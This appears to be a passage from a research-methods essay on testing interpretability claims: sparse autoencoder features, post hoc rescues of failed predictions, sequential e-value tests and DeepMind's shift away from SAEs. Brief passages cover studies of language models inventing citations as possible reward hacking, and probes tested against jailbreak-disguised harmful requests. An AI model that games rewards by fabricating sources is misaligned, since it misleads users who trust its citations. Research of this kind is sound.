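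The claim of a match is too strong, though. The headline comparison selects the best baseline for each metric, taking the probing score of 0.69 from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline achieved both. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds. Some of the editing comparisons could hardly have distinguished the trained SAEs from the baselines. At layer 19, for example, every BatchTopK score fell between 0.491 and 0.512.

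The baselines are also only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 per cent of its squared length in a learned direction. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced this share to about 10 per cent, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE found the right features, but the study does not show that training adds nothing. For F, the researcher could train several frozen-decoder SAEs, repeat her search in each, and check whether their best features produce as large a D on new sentences.

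### Real correlations without the claimed effect

A feature can pass correction for multiple comparisons and still have no effect on the behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 Small on 300 prompts like "John gave a drink to" and looked for SAE features that were more active when the model named the wrong person. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed Holm's correction. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on failures as on successes (d = 2.93).

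The feature was responding to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. This suggested that the cryptographic meaning was interfering with the task, but deleting the feature lowered accuracy on the 45 prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent instead of restoring it. (Nine other features had nearly the same effect size, so deleting one may have left similar information in place.)

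The failures on "keys" persisted across five sets of prompts, the original and four new ones, at rates between 75 and 93 per cent. The feature ranked first in only one of the five. Small changes easily reorder features that are nearly tied, so the lower rankings are weaker evidence against replication than they may seem. Checking whether the feature's effect size held up in each set would have been a better test.

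*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a correlation may not predict the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some directions. If an ablation moves them in another direction, the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, gave the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of ablations that had an effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a linear probe. One reason is that a probe reading only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only earlier in the text.

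### An audit of inactive features

A toy model allows a stricter check, because the researcher knows its true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. He then trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one on the network's activations, and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. A match counted as "causally inert" if the SAE feature was never active in 500 samples that contained the true feature, since deleting it from those samples can't change anything.

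| SAE | Matches examined | Causally inert |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded, first run | All 22, whatever their similarity | 17 |
| Good, first run | All 22 | 2 |
| Degraded, rerun | 18 with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 3 |
| Good, rerun | 22 with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 2 |
| Published SAE for GPT-2 Small | 7 of 83 concepts with a similarity of at least 0.50 | 1 |

The first result, 17 of 22, is a share of all the matches, although the abstract describes it as up to 77 per cent of features that pass the 0.90 threshold. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. The rerun gives the more relevant figure of 3 in 18, but the same code gave 4 in 19 on a Windows computer because of rounding.

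The inert matches in the good SAE arose because the toy network had stored some features as exact opposites, such as features 1 and 8, and the SAE used one direction for both. Since an SAE's features can't have negative activity, that direction was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the similarity, so feature 8 still scored 0.9997. The measure that Song and colleagues used to compare dictionaries also ignores the sign. When the researcher looks for F in other SAEs, she should require a positive similarity.

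"Causally inert" also describes these cases too broadly. Pushing the activations in reverse along the shared direction raised feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The match therefore worked well for steering feature 8, although it was useless for detecting it. Bal warns that the counts come from tiny models, with one training run per SAE in the rerun, and should not be read as rates for real language models.

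### Significant effects of negligible size

The largest of these studies, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested features that respond to one word and its variants. It deleted these features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Deletion significantly lowered the logit of the feature's word in 178 of the layers after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, though many of the effects were small.

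A significant average for a layer doesn't mean that most of its features matter. In a sample of 26,594 features, deleting a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58 per cent of those that respond to numbers, but for only 13 per cent of those that respond to content nouns, which made up half the sample. A change of 0.1 changes a word's odds relative to another word by about 10 per cent. Part of the effect may also arise because Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions resemble the word's own embedding. GPT-2 reuses its embeddings to produce its output, so removing such a direction near the last layer lowers that word's logit almost automatically.

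The results also depended on the SAE family and the measure. In the LlamaScope family, deleting a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 70 per cent of 2,872 features. Yet the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 per cent of the time, so Cho and colleagues call these features locally redundant. Features from two other families had more lasting effects. A claim that a feature is "necessary" should therefore specify the SAE family, the measure and the smallest effect that counts as material.

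### Failed replications and small samples

A replication can also miss a real effect because the second sample is too small. Suppose that, in the example with 50 real effects, the researcher tests her 155 candidates on a second sample a quarter the size of the first. About 17 will replicate, three of them by chance. About 29 of the 138 that fail will be real effects.

For a single feature, her verdict rule already separates a failed replication from an inconclusive one. If F's original estimate of D was 12 points, a new interval from −1 to 3 means the replication failed, while one from −3 to 13 is inconclusive and even includes the original estimate. She can't keep adding sentences until the answer is clear unless she planned a test that allows repeated checks.

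The same caution applies when a study finds no difference from a baseline. With three seeds each, the gap in single-feature probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Bal found one inert feature out of seven in GPT-2 Small, which is even less informative because the interval for the true rate runs from below 1 per cent to 58 per cent.

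The researcher should base the size of the second sample on her materiality threshold, as she did for D. The discovery estimate is probably too high, so basing the sample size on it could make the replication uninformative.

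## How explaining failures afterwards weakens a test

Suppose the second sample is large enough and F still fails. On 1,000 new sentences, the interval for D runs from −2 to 4 points in all three SAEs, which is below the threshold of five, so the verdict is "falsified". A researcher who has spent months on F can usually think of a reason the test was unfair, and she may be right. But if she accepts that reason without testing it, the experiment had little chance of counting against her claim.

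### Five ways to rescue feature F

She could narrow the claim. She sorts the results by topic, finds that D is 8 points on sentences about buildings, and concludes that F handles negation in descriptions of buildings. But if the true effect is one point for every topic and there are ten topics of 100 sentences each, the highest D among them will typically be about 8 by chance. McCann argues that fixing a threshold in advance prevents researchers from retreating to a weaker claim without saying so, but this works only if they accept the test's result.

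She could change the metric and report the model's probabilities instead of its answers, since deleting F might lower the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.90 without changing any answer. Both measures are reasonable. Hu and colleagues note that activation patching results can vary with the metric and with how researchers corrupt the input, so someone who looks for a more favourable measure may well find one.

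She could add components by deleting F together with two other features. If the rate of "no" answers then falls by 9 points, she can claim that the model uses all three. But deleting more features does more damage whether or not F contributes to it, and her control deletion removed only one feature.

She could blame the failure on her method, since the SAE's direction may be a poor copy of the one the model uses, or later components may have compensated when she deleted it.

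Finally, she could propose a hidden moderator, a condition that changes the size of the effect. Perhaps F matters only when the model's confidence in its answer is low, and most of the test sentences were easy.

Any of these explanations could be true, but she could have offered them just as easily if the model made no use of F.

### What survival is worth

Suppose the original prediction would succeed with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A success favours the claim by 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1, and a failure counts against it by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. Now suppose the researcher explains away 80 per cent of failures, whether the claim is true or not. The probability that the claim survives is then

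0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98 if it is true, and

0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 if it is false.

If a reader is told only that the claim survived, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 0.98/0.86, or about 1.14 to 1. A reader who gave the claim an even chance beforehand should raise that estimate only to 53 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after a pass that did not depend on explaining away a failure.

| Failures explained away | Survives if true | Survives if false | Evidence from survival |
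|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.09 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.46 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.14 to 1 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |

The evidence is lost because the reader can't tell a success from a failure that was explained away. If the researcher reports the failure along with her explanation, the reader can still count the failure as 7 to 1 evidence against the claim. The explanation should change his mind only if she would be more likely to find it if the claim were true than if it were false.

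Some rescues also involve a new significance test, such as one on another metric. If F has no effect and she runs five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Results from different metrics on the same sentences are correlated, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but a reader who sees only the successful test will assume it is 5 per cent.

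### An amendment that protected its claim

Researchers can also adopt a rule in advance that lets them explain away every failure. Naboulsi (2026) nearly adopted such a rule in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for what a model's trainers want while doing worse at what they actually want. Naboulsi wanted to know whether this explains why language models invent citations, since an answer with fake sources looks well supported to anyone who doesn't check them.

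One experiment compared a prompt that asked for at least two academic citations with a prompt that asked for a long answer and did not mention sources. The comparison matters because longer answers leave more room for invented citations. Let Δ be the percentage of answers with an invented citation under the first prompt minus the percentage under the second. The preregistration had rules for interpreting a Δ of at least 5 points and a Δ between −5 and 5, but none for a Δ of −5 or below. An exploratory run on a different model then suggested that a Δ of −5 or below was the most likely result, so Naboulsi drafted an amendment.

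| Result | Draft amendment | Final amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Δ of 5 or more | The request for citations drives the effect | The same |
| Δ between −5 and 5 | The question stays open until there are more data | The claim is not supported |
| Δ of −5 or less | The result is evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking | The claim loses, and answer length may explain the effect |

The draft let the reward-hacking thesis survive in all three rows, so no result could have counted for or against it (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1). Two rounds of critical review caught the problem before the main experiment had produced any results. The final version also specified a single formula for Δ, because two reasonable formulas gave −2 and −7 on the exploratory data, and these values fall in different rows.

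In the main experiment, Δ was at least 12.6 points, so the new row never applied. Readers who see that number can draw the same conclusion under either version, but under the draft they would have learned nothing from the statement that the thesis had survived.

### When the instrument really is at fault

No experiment tests a claim on its own. The prediction about F also depends on the assumptions that the SAE isolates the right direction, that subtraction removes it without other damage, that the control is a fair comparison, and that the number of "no" answers measures the behaviour. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

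Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds recover their song. The brief silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does. Someone who used only one of these methods could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the bird needs the region to sing.

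The researcher is therefore right to suspect her instrument. Suppose it breaks one time in five, and a broken instrument always makes the prediction fail. The probability of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if the claim is true and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 if it is false. A failure now counts against the claim by 2.7 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. It counts the full 7 to 1 if a separate check shows that the instrument worked, and is no evidence if the check shows that it was broken. For F, she could run this check by deleting a feature with an established effect on "no" answers and seeing whether the effect appears.

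Naboulsi's study included such a check. A program looked up each citation and accepted those it could find. The preregistration required an amendment if more than 8 per cent of the accepted citations in a sample were wrong. A blind check by hand found that 8 of 20 were invented, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine 6,852 accepted citations. The correction raised Δ from 12.6 to 28.4 points.

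This correction deserves some suspicion because it helped the claim. It changed answers only from clean to fabricated, and more answers could change this way under the citation prompt (26 per cent) than under the length prompt (15 per cent). Naboulsi reported both the corrected and uncorrected figures, and the claim passes even on the uncorrected one.

### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged repairs to a theory by their predictions. He called a repair progressive if it predicted something nobody expected and later observations confirmed it, and ad hoc if it only explained away the failure.

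An explanation offered after a failed prediction can be right or wrong, and astronomy has a famous example of each. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within one degree of the position he had calculated. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both explanations relied on an unseen planet, and only searching for the planets could show which explanation was right.

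### Backup heads and self-repair

Interpretability has a case similar to that of the unseen planet. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. They found three "name mover" attention heads that help write the right name to the output. If the model relied on these heads, ablating them should have badly damaged its answers. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Wang and colleagues proposed that backup heads take over when the name movers are missing, and listed eight.

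On its own, this explanation looks like an attempt to rescue the original claim, because it attributes the failure to the ablation and adds components to the circuit. But it also implies that compensation should appear in other models and tasks, and later studies found it there. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how a language model recalls facts and reported that ablating one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable change in the output.

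These studies show that self-repair happens, but not that it explains the original result. Gong and colleagues tested that more directly by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not compensate. Freezing them reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.57 logits, as expected if the backups had been hiding damage. But the total loss of 0.85 was only a third of the original lead, so the backups account for part of the model's resilience and something else must account for the rest.

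Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much more their ablation mattered once they had removed the name movers. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so about two thirds of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. The ranking was much less informative elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, it correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

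Researchers still disagree about what the backup components do. *The Hydra Effect* points out that a model never undergoes this kind of ablation in normal use, so spare components seem like a waste of parameters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components respond to the main signal all the time, rather than switching on only after an ablation, and that the ablation merely changes that signal.

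To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead of simply deleting it. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it favours the opposite answer. They proposed that a component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution when the signal is absent and γ is the strength of its response. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. A component that switched on only after the signal had fallen below some level would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

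They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. In four models that judged statements true or false, the typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test supports a smooth response but does not show that it must be linear. In the GPT-2 circuit Wang and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all with a negative γ.

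Some of Gong and colleagues' results fit this account too. The backups already contributed 0.57 logits to the right answer before the ablation and 1.68 after it, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. So the repair Wang and colleagues proposed has led to successful new predictions, although "backup" may be a misleading name for these heads.

This history makes self-repair a plausible explanation for F's failure, but anyone whose ablation has no effect could offer the same explanation. To use it, the researcher has to show that compensation occurred in her own experiment.

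### A failed theory of forgotten rules

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found a defect in their measurement after a theory they were testing had failed. They trained small language models on web text and watched them learn that "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". In one run, the model got 94 per cent of such test items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule.

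Their critical-frequency theory was that a rule survives if the text supports it often enough compared with a competing pattern, such as the greater frequency of "he". They measured this with a support ratio,

(examples supporting the rule + 1) / (examples supporting the competitor + 1),

and registered two ranking predictions before looking at any counts. Both failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
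| Rules with higher ratios end with higher accuracy at each of three training budgets | Rank correlations of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.5 |
| The two gender rules that collapsed have the lowest ratios | Their ratios were 6.94, above those for negation (4.85) and for "a" and "an" (2.50) |

The correlations were weak evidence either way, because each covered only three or four rules. With three unrelated rules, chance alone gives a correlation of −0.5 or lower half the time. The second failure was clearer, but Li and Sreedhar then found that their counter was defective. It had counted no examples for girls' names in the web text, and the ratios that decided the test were based on 5 to 85 counts.

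A simpler counter, based on pairs of adjacent tokens, gave ratios of 0.46 and 0.50 for the two rules that had collapsed. No other rule had a ratio below 1 in either of the two collections of text that Li and Sreedhar studied. This result fits the theory, since a rule should lose when the text contradicts it more often than it supports it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they already knew which rules had collapsed when they found it. A counter that ranked the six rules at random would put those two at the bottom one time in 15. Someone who could choose among five such counters would find at least one that did so 29 per cent of the time.

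Li and Sreedhar recorded both predictions as failures, even though the defect gave them an excuse to call the predictions impossible to score. They presented the new counter's result as a description of the data and saved the test of the revised theory for a set of models they had trained but not yet examined.

This is a sound way to handle a repair, but the planned test may be too easy. The models not yet examined differ from the earlier ones only in their random seeds, so the support ratios will be the same, and a success would mostly show that the same rules collapse again. A more severe test would use the new counter to predict whether rules that were not used to choose it will collapse.

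They did make one riskier prediction, that the "she" rule would collapse on a collection of children's stories, where it normally survives, if they edited the collection to bring its support ratio down to about 0.46. The rule collapsed in all three runs, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so they had to discard the result under a validity gate.

Another experiment in the same study shows how to test a hidden moderator. Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the lost rule by adding supporting sentences to the web text, but the rule did not recover in any run. Timing may have been the reason, because about 36 per cent of the added sentences came after the rule had collapsed. To test this, they registered a new prediction and trained three models that received all the extra sentences before the usual point of collapse. None recovered the rule by the end of training, although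 one followed it perfectly while it was still receiving the extra sentences.

The timing explanation therefore failed its test, though not conclusively. If early sentences restored the rule half the time, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight.

### Labelling a repair and testing it

The researcher can apply the same approach to F in four steps:

1. Leave the original verdict as "falsified".
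2. Write down the repaired claim as a new hypothesis, label it "post hoc", and list every other explanation and analysis she tried.
3. State a new result that the repair predicts, and a result that would make her give it up.
4. Test the repair once, on data that she used neither in the failed test nor in devising the repair.

The third step is the hardest because the repair has to predict something beyond the failure it was designed to explain. The table gives a suitable prediction for each way of rescuing F.

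| Repair | What it has to predict on new sentences |
|---|---|
| F handles negation only in descriptions of buildings | D is above 5 points for buildings and clearly smaller for other topics |
| F changes probabilities but not answers | Deleting F lowers the probability of "no" by a preset amount more than deleting the control |
| F works together with two other features | Deleting all three beats deleting three control features by 5 points, and much of the effect disappears if F is left in place |
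| Later heads compensate for F | D rises above 5 points when those heads can't respond |
| F matters only when the model is unsure | D is above 5 points on questions below a preset level of confidence and clearly smaller on the rest |

To test for compensation, she divides the new sentences in two. On one half, she finds the ten attention heads whose support for "no" grows most when she deletes F. On the other half, she holds those heads at their normal outputs and deletes F again, then deletes the control feature instead. She also repeats the experiment with ten randomly chosen heads, because freezing any part of a model can change its behaviour.

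If D rises above five points only when she freezes the chosen heads, she has evidence that the model uses F and that other heads can make up for its loss. If D stays below five points, she drops this explanation. She should decide beforehand how many repairs she will test and correct for that number, because testing all five at the 5 per cent level would again give her a 23 per cent risk of a false positive.

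## Rules for when to stop collecting data or abandon a hypothesis

So far the researcher has mostly fixed the number of sentences in advance and analysed them once. But she may want to stop early when the answer looks obvious, or add sentences when it doesn't. She also has to decide when to give up on F, and eventually whether to keep working on SAEs. If she makes any of these decisions after seeing the results, she can keep going until she gets the answer she hoped for.

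### How repeated looks raise false positives

Suppose that deleting F has exactly the same effect as deleting the control feature. The researcher plans to use 1,000 sentences, but she runs a significance test at the 5 per cent level after every 200 and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance that she reports an effect is then about 14 per cent, because random variation has five opportunities to produce a significant result. (This is lower than the 23 per cent for five independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier sentences.)

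| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If she kept adding sentences without limit, she would eventually get a significant result. Her verdict rule has the same weakness because it relies on 95 per cent intervals. Over five looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value of D is also 14 per cent.

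A researcher who wants to test the data several times during collection can plan those tests in advance and use a stricter significance level at each, so that the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5 per cent. The table shows how low the p-value must be for her to stop at each test under two standard designs.

| Sentences so far | Pocock design | O'Brien-Fleming design |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
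| 400 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 600 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 800 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but keeping 90 per cent power would require raising the maximum sample by about 21 per cent. The O'Brien-Fleming design requires only about 3 per cent more, because it leaves nearly all of the allowed false-positive risk for the final analysis.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

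Both designs assume that she knows how many times she will look. E-values remove this requirement. An e-value can be understood as the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with one unit of money and chooses bets that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true, so on average she could not expect to gain. If her total grows large anyway, she has evidence against the hypothesis. Under the null hypothesis,

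P(the running e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α,

so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often she looks.

For F, the null hypothesis could be that the two deletions are equally likely to remove a "no" answer. Only sentences where the two deletions lead to different answers affect the bet. She multiplies her total by 1.4 whenever only the deletion of F removes the "no", and by 0.6 whenever only the control deletion does. Under the null hypothesis, these two outcomes are equally likely, and 1.4 and 0.6 average to 1, so the bet is fair. Here is an invented run with 100 sentences in each batch.

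| Batch | Only deleting F removes "no" | Only deleting the control removes "no" | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 25.6 |

She can stop after the third batch and reject the null hypothesis. An ordinary test would already have been significant after the second batch, but hers requires more evidence because it lets her check the results as they come in. She can pause at 11.5, decide the result is unclear, and collect another batch without invalidating the test. She may also change the size of her bets, as long as she sets each one before seeing the sentences it applies to.

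This bet tests only whether there is any difference. To test her threshold of five points, she can score each sentence as x = 1 if only deleting F removes the "no", −1 if only deleting the control does, and 0 otherwise. She then multiplies her total by

1 + λ(x − 0.05),

where λ is the size of the bet. A large total is evidence that D is above five points. A second bet with the sign reversed, 1 + λ(0.05 − x), tests whether D is below five. If she requires a total of 40 for either verdict, the chance of a wrong one is at most 5 per cent.

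Early stopping can save a lot of work, but not in every run. If F has no effect, the deletions give different results on a fifth of the sentences, and λ is 0.25, she will need about 600 sentences on average to reach "falsified", and about one run in seven will take more than 1,000.

### An e-value test for SAE features

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* used this approach to test which SAE features a behaviour depends on. Khera computed a running e-value for each candidate feature from paired ablations, then selected features with the e-BH procedure, which adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg method to e-values. Selecting k of K candidates at a false discovery rate of α requires the kth largest e-value to be at least K/(αk). The procedure controls the false discovery rate however the features are correlated.

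Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task and recovered six at the 5 per cent level. To select six of 89 features, e-BH requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, whereas a single planned test requires 20.

Model-X knockoffs, a comparison method, recovered none of the features from the same data. This method creates an artificial copy of each feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own with the outcome. It selects a feature only if the feature predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy does. The comparison may have favoured e-values. At a 5 per cent limit, the standard knockoff method must select at least 20 features or none, so it would have returned nothing even if it had ranked the same six features at the top. Khera also generated the copies from a Gaussian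 distribution, which poorly describes SAE features that are inactive most of the time.

Five of the six features had published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody has a list of the correct features for GPT-2, and some of the 83 rejected features may have suitable labels too. Khera found no false discoveries in ten seeds on an artificial task with known answers, which is a better check. The procedure recovered features with large effects more often than those with small ones, so a feature it leaves out may still matter.

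### Extra seeds and second chances

A researcher can also get a second look by training more SAEs. Suppose F's role is an illusion, but each SAE has a 10 per cent chance of supporting the claim anyway. Under the rule "at least two of three SAEs", the claim passes about 3 per cent of the time. If she trains three more SAEs whenever the claim fails and still requires only two successes in total, it passes about 11 per cent of the time.

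Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, shows how to write a rule against this. He had one language model write tests for a program and another write more tests to catch deliberately planted defects that the first set had missed. In five attempts on the same program, the first model's tests, which were the starting point for the second, caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 defects. A researcher could therefore influence the result by choosing which attempt to use.

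Otterson therefore never repeated a run that had produced a valid result. For his second experiment, he allowed at most three starting sets of tests for each replicate and seven for each program. His software accepted or rejected each set using mechanical validity checks, regardless of how many defects the set caught. If a run crashed, he repeated it once, and if it crashed again, he recorded the result as missing.

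The first experiment had needed a similar rule, but Otterson wrote it late. A software fault made one run fail four times before he committed to recording the result as missing if the fifth attempt also failed. It did, and he followed the rule. For F, the researcher could allow a replacement SAE only when one fails a validity gate, and treat any further SAEs as a new study that also reports the old ones.

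Exploratory findings need a different rule because they should get a proper test but not unlimited retests. If a false finding gets a new test at the 5 per cent level each time it fails, it has about a 50 per cent chance of passing within 14 tests. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, allowed each finding one fresh preregistered test, with no retest if it failed. The data that had suggested a finding could not count towards its confirmation.

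İşcan studied how small language models retry programming problems they have failed to solve. In an earlier experiment, showing a model only its failed program seemed to work worse than either giving it the problem afresh or showing it the program with examples of the tests it failed. Each alternative solved a net 18 more of the 290 cases. Both findings were unplanned, and İşcan repeated the two comparisons with new random seeds.

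| Comparison with showing only the failed program | Earlier experiment | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the problem afresh | 28 cases better, 10 worse | 25 better, 7 worse |
| Adding examples of failed tests | 27 better, 9 worse | 21 better, 3 worse |

The net difference was 18 in every comparison, and both findings passed, so they are unlikely to have come from lucky outputs. But İşcan reused the same 290 combinations of model and problem, which means the fresh test does not show that the findings hold for new problems.

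Limiting the number of tests can also make a researcher abandon a real effect. İşcan calculated that the fresh test had 72 and 83 per cent power for the two findings if the effects were as large as before, but only between 16 and 38 per cent if they were half as large. First estimates tend to be too high, so a smaller true effect was quite possible, and the rule would probably have ended research on it. İşcan had planned to describe a non-significant result in the expected direction as "failed to confirm" rather than as a refutation, but the rule would have banned another test either way. Researchers who allow only one test should therefore base its sample size on the materiality threshold, as in a replication.

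### Continuing with no surviving hypothesis

A preset rule can also require a researcher to continue after every hypothesis has failed. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied whether a language model's confidence tracks the truth of its answers during a conversation. Before generating any data, he registered a stopping rule and two hypotheses about what happens when a user tries to persuade the model of a wrong answer.

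| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A probe on the model's activations predicts whether its new answer is correct better than its stated confidence does | The advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and missed both registered thresholds |
| Stated confidence rises, while the probe's estimate that the answer is correct does not | Stated confidence fell by 0.17 |

Tran classed the first hypothesis as inconclusive and the second as failed. He had decided in advance that in this situation he would continue with no surviving hypothesis. He then looked for patterns in the data and noticed that the model's answers depended mainly on whether the user supplied an answer. On 200 trivia questions, asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again corrected none of its mistakes, while supplying the right answer corrected 65.

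The rule prevented Tran from reporting his original hypotheses as successes or replacing them with the new pattern without saying so. He labels the later findings exploratory, except those from two further studies that he preregistered. But the rule didn't limit how long he could search or how many patterns he could try. If a project may continue after both hypotheses miss their thresholds, the thresholds limit what the researcher can claim but don't end the project.

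Tran later found that, in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's reading rose on answers that stayed wrong. The result looked very general, but he had fitted the probe on the same questions. When he tested it on questions he had not used for fitting, the result held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support from Llama-3-8B, and failed on the other four models he tried.

Continuing was still reasonable, since the failed hypotheses did not make the data useless. A stronger rule would also have set a limit on exploration and required any new finding to pass a test on new questions before being treated as a conclusion. For F, the researcher could allow herself one month to find a replacement and then one test of the best candidate. If that candidate fails, she stops looking for a single negation feature in this model.

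### DeepMind's decision to move away from SAEs

It is harder to abandon a method than a hypothesis, because a method can fail at one task and succeed at another. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to fundamental SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision and reported the experiments behind it.

The researchers wanted a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful requests. A linear probe that reads all of a model's activations might learn accidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to rely more on the relevant concepts, and so to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately. They trained probes on 4,046 requests to a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other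 datasets. Some of the test requests were disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen.

The ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests, the reverse of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

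Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help find a flaw in the training data. An SAE feature for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. Smith and colleagues removed this difference before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

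### Whether DeepMind had set a stopping criterion

Smith and colleagues had decided what would count as success. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something new possible and should at least come close to a good baseline. But the researchers give no score, deadline or number of failures that would have ended the research, and they write that the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own".

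The decision rested on several kinds of evidence. Other groups had reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. A parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns in data. According to the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines and were encouraged by early results, but the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

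Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team gave a similar account in an online exchange with the interpretability researcher Sam Marks. Nanda listed several failed applications of SAEs, their known faults and how narrow their successes had been. He added that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

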